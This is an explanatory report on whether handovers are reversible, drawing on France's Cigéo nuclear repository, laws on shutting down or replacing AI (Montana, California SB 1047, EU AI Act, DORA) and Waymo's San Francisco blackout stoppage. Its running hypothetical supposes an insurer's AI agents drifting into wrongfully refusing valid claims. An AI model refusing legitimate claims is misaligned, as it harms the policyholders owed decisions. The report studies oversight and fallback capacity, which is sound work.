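France plans to build its repository, Cigéo, on the border between Meuse and Haute-Marne in the east of the country. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi précisant les modalités de création d'une installation de stockage* (2016), which became the Act of 25 July 2016, defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages, or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste.

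The definition concerns what people can still decide and doesn't require anyone to restore an earlier condition. A generation that reviews the project and continues as planned has still used its reversibility, provided it could have chosen differently. Retrieving waste packages is one of the options the law protects, but only for a period consistent with the plan for operating and closing the site.

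The Act turns this capacity into duties that somebody can check:

- The licence must set a minimum period of reversibility, which cannot be shorter than 100 years.
- Reviews of how the principle is working must take place at least every five years.
- Operation must begin with a pilot phase, during which every package stays easy to retrieve and the operator runs retrieval tests.
- After the pilot phase, the government must present a bill that adapts the conditions of reversibility, before the nuclear regulator can authorise full operation.
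- Only an Act of Parliament can authorise final closure.

The retrieval tests matter because a claim of reversibility is hard to check on paper. The NEA found that where national rules required retrievability, operators had at most to argue that retrieval would be possible, although several countries had run experiments anyway. Similarly, an insurer that says it could return to human claims handling has only an argument until it tries to do so with real files.

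Cigéo is not yet far enough along for any of these duties to apply in practice. On 16 January 2023, Andra, the French waste agency, applied for permission to create the site. In November 2025, the nuclear regulator's opinion, ASNR's *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* (2025), found the safety case mature enough for this stage, though World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves safety case for French repository* reports that Andra will have to supplement it before the pilot phase can begin. The parliamentary office for science and technology filed its own evaluation, Amblard and Salmon's *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* (2026), in June 2026. Andra's timetable, as reported in a decision by the public debate commission (CNDP, 2025), put the public inquiry in autumn 2026. The Autorité environnementale's *Demande d'autorisation de création du centre de stockage de déchets radioactifs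 Cigéo* gives 2028 as the expected year of the decree creating the site.

### An option that may expire too early

The reasons for wanting to retrieve waste may apply mostly after the 100-year minimum has passed. Future engineers may find a use for the waste or a way to make it harmless, or the repository may perform worse than expected. Barthe objected that the technology will probably take a long time to develop, and that predictions of a repository's performance become less reliable the further ahead they extend. Meanwhile, retrieval gets harder every decade and is no longer realistic once the site closes.

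The objection is weaker against a third reason, which is to correct mistakes made while filling the repository. People may well discover a damaged container or a badly built cell while the tunnels are still open. So whether 100 years is long enough depends on what people expect to learn and when, because an option is useful only if the information arrives before the option expires.

An organization that hands work to AI faces the same problem on a shorter schedule. If most of its experienced staff leave within two years and drift tends to appear in the fourth, it can go back most easily before it has much reason to. A promise to "review the handover after five years" is of little use unless somebody has checked which ways of reversing it will still exist by then.

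The NEA recommends that decision-makers agree in advance on when they will reconsider earlier steps and what criteria they will use. It also acknowledges that flexibility declines over time and says the public should know this. It aims to keep the effort of reversal reasonable, which is a more modest and credible goal than making reversal effortless.

### Can keeping the way back open make things less safe?

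The obvious way to keep waste retrievable is to leave the tunnels open for longer, but someone then has to maintain, monitor and guard them. Spent fuel contains plutonium, so waste that is easier for its owners to reach may also be easier to steal. An open repository also depends on institutions staying competent and funded, and the purpose of burying the waste was to free later generations from that dependence.

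Some measures avoid this trade-off. A more durable container costs more, but it improves safety and makes retrieval easier. Where safety and retrievability conflict, the NEA puts safety first, and French law makes reversibility subject to the protection of health, safety and the environment. The NEA also says regulators must be satisfied that a closed repository is safe without relying on retrieval. Otherwise an agency could go ahead with an immature project by arguing that someone could always remove the waste later.

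Refusing to provide for retrieval is also risky, because the public may reject a project it cannot reverse, leaving the waste in surface stores that may not be tenable in the long term. The safety objection is therefore a good reason to limit how long the tunnels stay open and to choose retrieval measures carefully, but it isn't enough to rule them out.

The NEA's rule that a project must be safe without relying on reversal conflicts with the earlier arithmetic, in which keeping staff ready to take over could turn a bad handover into a good one. The NEA would not allow that reasoning for a closed repository, because nobody can promise that people will be watching the site in 3,000 years or will be able to dig. An organization that hands a function to AI can at least check every year that its staff are still ready. If it stops checking, it can't justify counting the ability to reverse the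 handover as a safety measure either.

### Bergen's two conditions

All these definitions assume burial and concern how much of it people can change. In *Reversible Experiments*, Bergen (2016) asks whether a society could give up burial itself. He treats a new technology as an experiment on society, which the experimenters may learn they ought to end. He counts the technology as reversible only if they can both stop its further development and deployment and undo its undesirable consequences. Hofbauer (2022) uses much the same definition in discussing proposals to cool the earth by reflecting sunlight.

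On the second condition, Bergen ranks four ways of undoing harm. The best is to remove the source of the problem and let the surroundings recover. The second best is to remove the source and rebuild what it damaged. If people cannot remove the source, they can contain it, and if that fails, they can compensate the victims. Burying nuclear waste is a form of containment, since the waste still exists and radioactive decay will take far longer to make it harmless than any institution has lasted.

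Bergen complains, in part, that containing the waste now makes a better solution harder later. Researchers are working on partitioning and transmutation, which would separate out some of the most persistent materials and convert them into shorter-lived ones. In theory, this could cut the time the waste stays dangerous to as little as 500 to 1,000 years. But by the time the process works on a large scale, much of the waste may lie behind filled tunnels or in glass that is hard to extract it from. Bergen concedes that the process would still leave some waste to contain, and that the plants it requires might prove just as hard to abandon.

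Bergen concludes that burial is "practically irreversible". The NEA calls it "in principle always a reversible technology", because a sufficiently determined society could dig the waste up even after the containers had failed. They disagree mostly because the NEA means that people can get the waste out, while Bergen means that they can get rid of the hazard and the policy. The NEA's claim is also of little use to planners, because it gives no deadline or budget. But Bergen's second condition seems too demanding for comparing policies. No available method of managing the waste would make it disappear, so every current alternative to burial fails the condition too.

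### How a plan becomes hard to stop

Bergen's first condition applies better to other fields. He argues that the United States would find it difficult or even impossible to switch from burial to something else within a reasonable time, even though it has never opened a repository for civilian high-level waste. He attributes this to lock-in, in which past choices make each further step along the same path more attractive than leaving it.

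The US government returned to burial after every failure. In 1970 it proposed a site at Lyons, Kansas, but the site was full of old oil and gas boreholes, and the government dropped the plan two years later. It then proposed retrievable storage on the surface, the easiest arrangement to reverse. Opponents feared that this would become a cheap permanent solution, and the government had abandoned the plan by 1975. President Carter's decision in 1977 to defer reprocessing indefinitely left the country with more waste that would stay dangerous for longer. A 1982 law called for repositories by 1998, and in 1987 Congress narrowed the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration gave up on that site in 2011, but burial remained official policy.

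Bergen, following the economist Paul David, attributes this persistence to many small commitments, each of which takes money or effort to undo. They include test sites, waste packaging, regulations, expert methods and the habit of judging every proposal by how well it contains the waste. The commitments depend on one another, so undoing one means undoing several. Money and attention given to burial also left less for the alternatives, which then looked unrealistic because nobody had developed them.

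The evidence suggests lock-in but does not prove it. Governments would also keep returning to burial if it were simply the best method available, and Bergen accepts that nobody can prove what they would have done if a better one had been available. The history does show that people can commit heavily to a technology before it has done any of the work. Similarly, if an insurer had announced the savings from a handover to AI, rewritten its procedures and stopped training new staff, its board might find the handover hard to cancel even before any AI agent had decided a claim.

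Bergen also observes that provisions for reversibility have not loosened the lock-in and may have strengthened it. They answered some critics of burial, which reduced the pressure to look for alternatives. This fits the finding that a firm invests more readily in a machine it can sell later. The firm is right to do so if it can actually get the resale price, but otherwise it has committed itself further than it realises.

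#### Three nuclear power programmes

*Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017) compares the reversibility of nuclear power programmes, rather than waste plans, in India, France and the United States.

He considers India's programme largely irreversible. Its nuclear department reported directly to the prime minister and worked in secrecy. Outsiders who doubted the programme's safety lacked the information to make their case, and no official body could act on it.

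France reversed one part of its nuclear programme, the choice of reactor. Its first reactors were a French design that the atomic energy commission valued for producing plutonium. The state electricity company, EDF, succeeded in having the programme judged by the price of electricity, and after 1968 France changed to an American design. The programme continued, and arguably did better for the change. In the terms used for the insurer, France rebuilt with a new provider and did not go back to an older way of doing the work.

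The United States stopped expanding nuclear power. Critics gained access to the courts, Congress broke up the agency that had both promoted and regulated the industry, and stricter safety rules raised costs until orders for new plants stopped in the late 1970s. But existing plants kept running and producing waste, so the country had met Bergen's first condition but not the second.

In Bergen's account, stopping a programme became possible when its parts no longer fitted together and people outside it had enough information and power to act. An organization can arrange the second requirement in advance, for example by giving an outside body access to its AI system's decisions and the authority to suspend the system. But Bergen also sees a tension between reversibility and usefulness, because much of what a technology does depends on the stable routines that people build around it. An insurer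 that changed none of its procedures to suit its AI agents could drop them easily, but would gain less from them.

### Work that nobody has to do

A repository is only partly comparable to a claims office. Its function is to keep waste away from people, and once the site closes, the rock and barriers do this without staff. Even while the site is operating, a halt is rarely urgent, because packages that are not yet underground can stay in supervised storage for years, whereas insurance claims can't wait that long.

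Nuclear waste disposal therefore hardly involves operational capability, the ability of people to do the work themselves. Future generations may need to know where the waste is and how to dig it up, but they will never have to contain it by hand. A closed repository would meet the same safety standard even if nobody alive remembered how to run it. This case therefore offers no evidence about whether a handover to AI is reversible only if people can still do the work.

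## What the law asks for: a stop, a new supplier or a return to human hands

A power grid or water system needs someone or something to run it at all times, so a legislature that wants people to be able to take one back from AI has to decide what should happen after the AI stops. Some rules only require an off switch. Others require a plan for changing suppliers, or enough staff who understand the work. In 2025, Montana considered a bill that required both a stop and a return to human control, but passed a version that required neither.

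### Montana's bill as introduced

Senate Bill 212, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), mainly limits regulation, allowing government bodies in the state to restrict the private, lawful use of computers only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. But the bill as introduced by Senator Daniel Zolnikov also imposed duties on anyone who let an AI system wholly or partly control a critical infrastructure facility. State law lists 22 categories of such facilities, including power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks, according to *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (MultiState, 2025).

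The organization using the AI, which the bill called the deployer, had three duties:

- It had to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time".
- When carrying out a full shutdown, it had to consider, as appropriate, any disruption to critical infrastructure.
- It had to adopt a plan, with a fallback mechanism, for continuing operations and keeping control of the facility without the AI. It had to test the plan and review it every year.

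The third duty was the most demanding because it required the facility to keep working, whereas a deployer could meet the second by considering disruption and still cause it. The required tests, like the retrieval tests planned for the French repository, would have checked that the facility could keep working.

The bill left the time limit vague. A town with full water tanks may have hours for someone to take over the pumps, while a power grid can fail within minutes if nothing balances supply and demand. A "reasonable" time could cover both, but an engineer can't design a fallback to that standard without first working out how long an outage the particular facility can tolerate.

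The bill also left unclear what had to stop. The first duty concerned the AI's control over the facility, but the bill's list of compelling public interests included making sure that the facilities themselves "can be shut down", and the bill never defined "full shutdown". The difference matters at a waterworks, where the pumps can keep running after the AI is off, but the taps will run dry if the whole plant stops for long.

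### Operating or supervising?

The bill didn't define "human control" either. Suppose a town uses an AI system to set the speed of its water pumps and the dose of chlorine, and then switches the system off. At least three arrangements might count as human control:

1. Operators read the gauges and set every pump and dose themselves.
2. An older controller follows fixed rules, while operators choose its settings and respond to its alarms.
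3. A second AI system takes over, and operators supervise it.

"Revert" suggests a return to whatever the town did before. For many utilities that would be the second arrangement, because they automated routine adjustments long before they used machine learning. A plant that has used AI since it opened would have nothing to revert to.

Some of the wording leaves room for the third arrangement. The fallback plan had to work without "the" AI system, which may refer only to the one the town had disabled. The plan also had to include redundancy, which engineers often provide with a spare system.

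However, the third arrangement makes the first duty almost meaningless. If supervising an AI counts as human control, then a town whose operators were supervising the first AI already had human control and had nothing to revert to. The duty makes more sense if "human control" means that people decide how the plant runs, which amounts to operational capability. They could still use ordinary automation, just as the claims staff at the hypothetical insurer presumably used computers.

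The two readings lead to different staffing. Under the second arrangement, the town needs operators who know how much chlorine to add after heavy rain muddies the reservoir, while under the third it could manage with people who can read a dashboard and call a supplier. The bill's wording was loose enough that a deployer could have argued for the third to save money.

### What Montana enacted

The duty never became law, so no court will have to settle the question. The Montana Legislature struck out all three duties in a committee amendment that Zolnikov himself requested. The Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) records that the bill passed the House on 28 March and that the governor signed it on 16 April. The tracker's heading still describes the bill as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", so anyone who reads only the heading will misunderstand the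 law.

The remaining duty is in section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code Annotated (2025), *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system*. The deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A plan the deployer has prepared under federal requirements satisfies this duty.

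The deployer only has to develop this policy "after deploying the system", and the section sets no deadline, so a deployer could hand control of a power plant to AI before considering the risks. The section doesn't require a test or an annual review. NIST's framework recommends having a way to disengage or deactivate a system that doesn't work as intended, but a deployer can consider that advice and decide not to follow it.

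The amendment also reduced the number of AI systems the duty covers. The original bill applied to any system based on machine learning, while the enacted version applies only to "critical" AI. The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) limits that term to systems designed and deployed to make a "consequential decision" or to be a substantial factor in one. The code doesn't define a consequential decision, but it excludes several kinds of system, including those intended for narrow procedural tasks and those that detect departures from an earlier pattern of decisions.

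Colorado's 2024 AI law used "consequential decision" to mean a decision about a person's access to things like jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court gave the phrase a similar meaning, an AI system that sets pump speeds might not be covered. A broader reading is more natural in a section on infrastructure, but the legislature could have removed the doubt by defining the phrase.

A less obvious change may make it harder for local governments to restore the shutdown duty. The original bill's first example of a compelling public interest was ensuring that people could shut down an AI-controlled facility and return it to human control. In the enacted version, the Montana Legislature replaced this example with ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. A county that wanted to require a fallback at a privately owned power plant could therefore no longer cite that example.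 It could still argue that the requirement protects the public, because the list of examples is not exhaustive.

The amendment doesn't include a reason for these changes. MultiState quotes Zolnikov as telling Pluribus News that most states were going in the wrong direction on AI regulation "because of fear-mongering". His view is consistent with the amendment, although he was talking about regulation in general. A Montana utility may still keep manual controls and trained operators, but section 2-10-205 does not require it to.

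### Rules centred on stopping

#### California's full shutdown

Montana's clause on disruption closely resembles one in California's Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The legislature passed that bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The California bill imposed its duty on the companies that develop AI models, rather than on the organizations that use them, as Montana's original bill did. The California bill covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost over $100 million, along with some models adapted from them. Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined this as ending the model's training, and ending the operation of the model and all its derivatives as far as the developer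 controlled them. The developer also had to describe in detail the conditions under which it would carry one out.

This definition is much clearer than Montana's about what has to stop. But it covers only what is "controlled by a developer", so if a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, other people's copies can keep running after the developer shuts down its own.

The shutdown could also stop a lot of useful work. Suppose the hypothetical insurer, a hospital and a water utility all rent the same model. A full shutdown would stop all three services at once, and the developer probably wouldn't know how long each customer could manage without the model. The bill required the developer to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A developer that did so might warn its customers or shut down the most dangerous versions first, but it could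 not give the water utility trained operators.

The disruption clause could therefore make the shutdown harder to use as customers came to depend on the model. If none of them had a fallback, a careful developer might conclude that stopping a misbehaving model would do more harm than leaving it on, as in one case of the earlier worked example. Montana's original bill addressed this problem more directly by requiring a fallback from the organizations that could build one.

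#### Europe's halt in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to intervene, or to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

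An overseer at the insurer could use the override power to approve a claim the agents had refused. This would help one family, but it isn't redirection, because the agents would still apply the same rule to the next claim.

Article 14 sets a stricter standard for how a system stops than the American clauses do. Those clauses only required a deployer or developer to consider disruption, whereas a system that can't halt in a safe state may not meet the European design requirement. But the article applies "safe state" to the AI system, and Stolte and colleagues point out that a safe state is a condition of the thing being controlled. A supplier can therefore make its software stop cleanly without knowing whether the town that bought it has anyone who can run the pumps.

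For a function with no safe state, such as balancing a power grid, a safe halt has to include a handover to people or to another system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But someone competent to notice that an AI system is misbehaving and stop it may not be competent to run the grid afterwards.

These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI embedded in products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry. Even then, Article 14 probably won't cover the hypothetical insurer's agents, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes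 risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't mention water damage claims.

### Rules centred on replacement

A different law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), already requires a European insurer to plan for losing its AI supplier. DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. When a technology service supports a critical or important function, Article 28(8) requires the firm to be able to end the contract without disrupting its business, breaching regulatory requirements, or harming the continuity and quality of its services to clients.

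To show that it can do this, the firm must have a comprehensive written exit plan, review it periodically and test it sufficiently. How much testing is enough depends partly on the firm's size and the complexity of its business. The firm must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house.

Article 30 requires the contract to provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps working while the firm makes the switch. This would let the insurer keep processing claims during the four months it needs to install a replacement.

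A transition period helps only if the old system is still fit to use. If the insurer is leaving because the agents refuse valid claims, the transition means four more months of wrongful refusals unless the insurer can redirect the agents. DORA's exit rule works best when the problem is the supplier, for example because it is going bankrupt or has raised its prices. The Pentagon's forced change of AI supplier in 2026 shows how such a move can go.

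DORA doesn't require the new provider to be human. "In-house" means the firm provides the service itself, so an insurer could comply by running an AI model on its own computers. This fits the definition of reversibility that lets one AI replace another. But switching suppliers in a weekend won't fix the first system's faults if the second shares them, a possibility raised in the worked example.

#### Giving up the activity

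The European Banking Authority's (EBA) 2019 guidelines on outsourcing cover banks and payment firms. A firm that outsources a critical or important function must be able to do at least one of three things within an appropriate time: transfer the function to another provider, take it back, or discontinue the business activities that depend on it.

Discontinuing an activity is reasonable when customers can easily go elsewhere. A bank that uses AI to approve car loans could stop offering new ones, and most of its customers would find another lender. But an insurer that stops selling home insurance still owes its existing policyholders a decision on their claims, and a town can't discontinue its water supply. Discontinuing the activity, the EBA's third option, therefore protects the bank more than the people who rely on the bank. This option reverses the handover only in the sense that nobody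 does the work any more.

These guidelines are due for replacement. In July 2025, the European Banking Authority (2025) opened a consultation on new ones for services other than information and communication technology, to fit alongside DORA. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expected the final version by April 2026, or possibly later, followed by a grace period, probably of two years, for updating contracts. A bank that rents an AI system would usually have to base its exit plan on DORA.

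#### Can the banks leave?

The best supervisory evidence on exits comes from ECB Banking Supervision, the arm of the European Central Bank that oversees the euro area's largest banks. These banks keep registers of their outsourcing contracts and rate how hard it would be to replace each provider or take the work back. In figures from February 2025, 82% of the critical functions that banks had outsourced to external providers were difficult or impossible to move to another provider, up from 80%. Of that 82%, 95% were also difficult or impossible to take back in-house.

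Multiplying the two figures shows that, for about 78% of this work, the banks themselves reported that neither of the two exits DORA envisages would be easy. The remaining exit is to give up the activity, which may be even less practical for something as basic as processing payments.

These figures don't prove that the exit plans would fail. The ECB counts "difficult" and "impossible" together, and a well-prepared bank might manage a difficult move. The figures also cover outsourcing of every kind, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. They appeared about a month after DORA began to apply, too soon to show whether it has helped. They also record only how hard banks think leaving would be, and it would be more useful to know how often banks have left and how long it took.

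A board that tells its regulator it could replace its AI supplier within four months should be able to say when it last tried to do so and how much of its work the attempt covered.

### A rule on retained staff

The American federal government faced a similar question when it handed work to contractors. An agency that outsources a function for many years may no longer employ anybody who can do the work or judge how well the contractor does it. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) provides guidance on avoiding this. The office clarified in a 2012 correction that the letter applies to defense as well as civilian agencies.

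The letter reserves "inherently governmental" functions, such as arresting people and awarding federal contracts, for federal employees. Contractors may take part in "critical" functions, which an agency needs to carry out its mission effectively and keep control of it. But federal employees must "perform and/or manage" enough of this work for the agency to stay effective and in control.

So an agency doesn't have to do the work itself. It has to have what the letter calls sufficient internal capability. This generally means enough trained and experienced employees to:

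- understand what the agency requires and come up with alternatives;
- manage the work and answer for the result;
- oversee any contractors;
- continue critical operations if a contractor defaults, "with in-house resources, another contractor, or a combination of the two".

The last item resembles DORA's choice between moving to a new supplier and bringing the function back in-house. Like DORA's exit rule, the American letter concerns the firm's plan, but it also concerns the people who would have to carry it out.

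About 30,000 of the roughly 30,350 comments on the draft were copies of a single form letter asking for critical functions to count as inherently governmental, so that only federal employees could perform them. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy refused because it thought contractors could properly do such work as long as the agency kept control. It also expected that many agencies could correct an overreliance on contractors by spending more on contract management, without taking the work back.

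#### Can people manage work they no longer do?

The argument for letting agencies manage without operating is that managing takes far fewer people. Suppose the hypothetical insurer had kept 40 of its 400 claims staff. At five claims a day each, they could decide only 200 claims a day, well short of the 600 the insurer needs in an emergency. But they would still be worth keeping to detect drift, because they could recheck one in ten of the agents' decisions, which should be enough to notice a doubling of wrongful refusals.

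That ability is likely to fade if they never decide a claim themselves. The letter deals with this by requiring agencies to reserve enough work for federal employees to build their knowledge and skills, provide continuity and retain institutional knowledge. This implies that the insurer should not only keep its 40 people on the payroll but also have them spend part of their time deciding new claims without first seeing what the agents decided.

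In its reply to the comments, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy also wrote that an official's review of a contractor's draft must not be a "rubber stamp", with the government completely dependent on the contractor's superior knowledge and unable to judge the draft or consider alternatives. In the letter itself, the office wrote that when time constraints or other conditions prevent an agency from managing a contractor effectively, having government employees do the work may be the only way to keep control of inherently governmental responsibilities.

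The point about time matters even more for AI than for contractors. A contractor's employees work at about the same speed as the officials who check them, but AI agents can make decisions much faster than any affordable number of people can review them. Rechecking a sample helps if the errors are common or easy to spot, but not if the agents make one ruinous decision in ten thousand. For work like that, "perform" and "manage" are not interchangeable, and "and/or" gives agencies too much freedom.

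The letter also doesn't account for an AI system that an agency runs on its own computers, which is neither a contractor nor a federal employee. Nobody had much reason to notice this gap in 2011. The duty to keep employees who perform or manage critical functions would still make sense, because it doesn't depend on who or what does the rest of the work. But the detailed rules on statements of work, contractor default and contract oversight would have nothing to apply to.

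The letter gives nobody a right to challenge an agency in court, and it is unclear whether it is still in force. It has no expiry date, and the Department of Energy still had its 2011 notice of the letter on its website in April 2026. But the notice is weak evidence, because old guidance can stay online after agencies stop using it.

### The rules compared

None of these rules specifies a time in minutes or a minimum level of service. The Prudential Regulation Authority's impact tolerances are more exact, although each insurer sets its own. Redirection also gets little attention, though it is often all an organization can do while it waits for a replacement.

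The table treats each rule as a complete answer to how people could reverse a handover to AI, but most of the drafters never intended their rules to be one.

| Rule | Halt | Redirect | Rebuild | Operate | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 as introduced (never law) | Yes, in a "reasonable" time | No | Partly, through the fallback plan | Probably, depending on what "human control" means | Facilities whose owners count supervising a second AI as human control |
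| Montana section 2-10-205 (in force) | No | No | No | No | Everything that the deployer's own policy omits |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, for models the developer controls | No | No | No | Customers with no fallback, and the public if others run copies |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 for stand-alone systems) | Yes, in a safe state | Partly, by overriding single outputs | No | No | The function after the halt, if nobody can take it over |
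| DORA, Article 28(8) (in force) | No | No | Yes, with a tested plan | Only if the firm chooses to use people | Clients, if the new AI has the same fault or the old one does harm during the move |
| EBA guidelines of 2019 (due for replacement) | Only by giving up the activity | No | Yes, as one of three options | Only if the firm chooses to use people | Customers who still need the service after the firm gives it up |
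| US Policy Letter 11-01 (status uncertain) | No | Yes, by managing the contractor | Yes, if a contractor defaults | Partly, since employees may manage without performing | Work that is too fast or too obscure for the remaining staff to check |

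## The San Francisco robotaxi stoppage of December 2025

A rule that an AI system must halt in a safe state, as in Europe's AI Act, applies to one system at a time. On 20 December 2025, driverless taxis in San Francisco stopped hundreds of times. Most of these stops would have done little harm on their own, but together they blocked junctions, buses and an ambulance.

The taxis belonged to Waymo, part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. That day a fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city, Fortune reported, and traffic lights went dark over a large area. Waymo operated about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the area without power, according to Waymo (2026), a filing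 to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state bodies that issue permits for robotaxis. The company at first refused to say how often its cars stalled, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, and gave a total three weeks later.

### From Saturday noon to Sunday afternoon

The times below come from Waymo's filing, the local news site Mission Local (2025), and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

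| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reaching the burning substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power, and 911 dispatchers start calling its hotline for first responders |
| About 5 pm | The cars' requests for help from remote staff rise well above the usual level |
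| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the taxi service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |
| Soon after 7 pm | Waymo announces the suspension |
| Sunday afternoon | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

The cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the outage area, nearly two per car. (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) wrongly reports these stops as more than 1,500 separate cars.) After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, people had to retrieve it. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks made 62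 retrievals and first responders made two, but the city has records of first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA considers this an undercount because staff were too busy to record every incident, but it says it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Calls to 911 rose by about 40% that day, and the large majority were unrelated to driverless cars.

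### How safe stops became an obstruction

When a traffic light is out, drivers are supposed to stop and then take turns. Waymo's software follows the same rule and usually proceeds without help. In uncertain cases, it requests confirmation from a remote agent, and the car waits for an answer. The agent advises the software but doesn't steer the car. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution.

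This design is sensible for a single car on an ordinary evening, because the answer usually comes promptly and other drivers can go around the car while it waits. On 20 December, many cars reached dark traffic signals at about the same time, and every car that needed an answer had to wait for the same remote staff.

A queue like this can grow fast. Suppose 800 cars share 20 agents and each answer takes half a minute, so the agents can handle 40 requests a minute. These figures are invented because none of the seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned would disclose how often remote staff intervene (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

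| Driving time between one car's requests | Cars standing still at any moment | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | About 10 | Half a minute |
| 16 minutes | 160 | 4 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 480 | 12 minutes |

A slight shortage of staff can stop a large part of a fleet. In the middle row, 640 moving cars produce 40 requests a minute, the most the agents can answer, so the other 160 cars stand still. If the cars needed help twice as often, three times as many would stand still. Five more agents would cut the original 160 to about 25, provided the requests arrived evenly.

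The stopped cars then hold up traffic, including other Waymo cars. In its filing, Waymo attributes some of the 1,593 stops to congestion and to erratic driving by other people. Mission Local described groups of up to five Waymo cars stalled at the same corner. A stop that is safe for one car may not be safe for a group, because other drivers may have no way around it.

Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline people needed to get the cars moved, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one of them stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately.

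### Suspending the service

Waymo could stop accepting passengers at any time, but its cars would still be on the street. To park or return to a depot, they had to drive through the same traffic and dark junctions. Shutting down the fleet safely therefore required most of the cars to keep working for a while, and the city received the most reports in the two hours after the suspension.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure", not a software fault in the cars. He thought the company couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having problems.

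The evidence mostly supports him. At 3 pm the cars were still crossing junctions where the traffic lights were out without much trouble, so most of them could probably have driven back or parked. By 6 pm many were in traffic jams they had helped cause.

At a City Hall hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives gave two reasons for waiting to suspend service, The Voice of San Francisco reported. They wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. The first reason is weak, because a taxi company can refuse new rides while it finishes current ones. The second is better, since few companies would suspend a service for a blackout they expected to end soon. But dispatchers had been calling the hotline since about 3 pm. Waymo had reason to act on weak evidence, because an unnecessary suspension would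 have cost it some fares and inconvenienced its customers, while the late one held up an ambulance.

### What has changed since

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars there more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. At the hearing, its representatives said that the company had improved staffing for major incidents, but they couldn't say how many staff it had added.

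The main fix lets the software make more decisions on its own. That is reasonable for dark signals, since the cars crossed many of them successfully, but it won't help with a flood or an earthquake. Remote staff are not always a reliable check either. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

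As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents are in the Philippines. The ratio may have been different in December, and we can't judge whether 70 agents are too few without knowing how many requests the cars make in a bad hour.

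In an early email quoted by LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson blamed the delays partly on the outage's "impact on local connectivity". Waymo's later blog post and its filing mention only the number of requests. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the engineering professor Billy Riggs argued that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that regulators were wrong to require one. If lost connections did contribute, programming the cars to get out of the way without help would do more good than hiring more agents, because disconnected cars couldn't have reached them.

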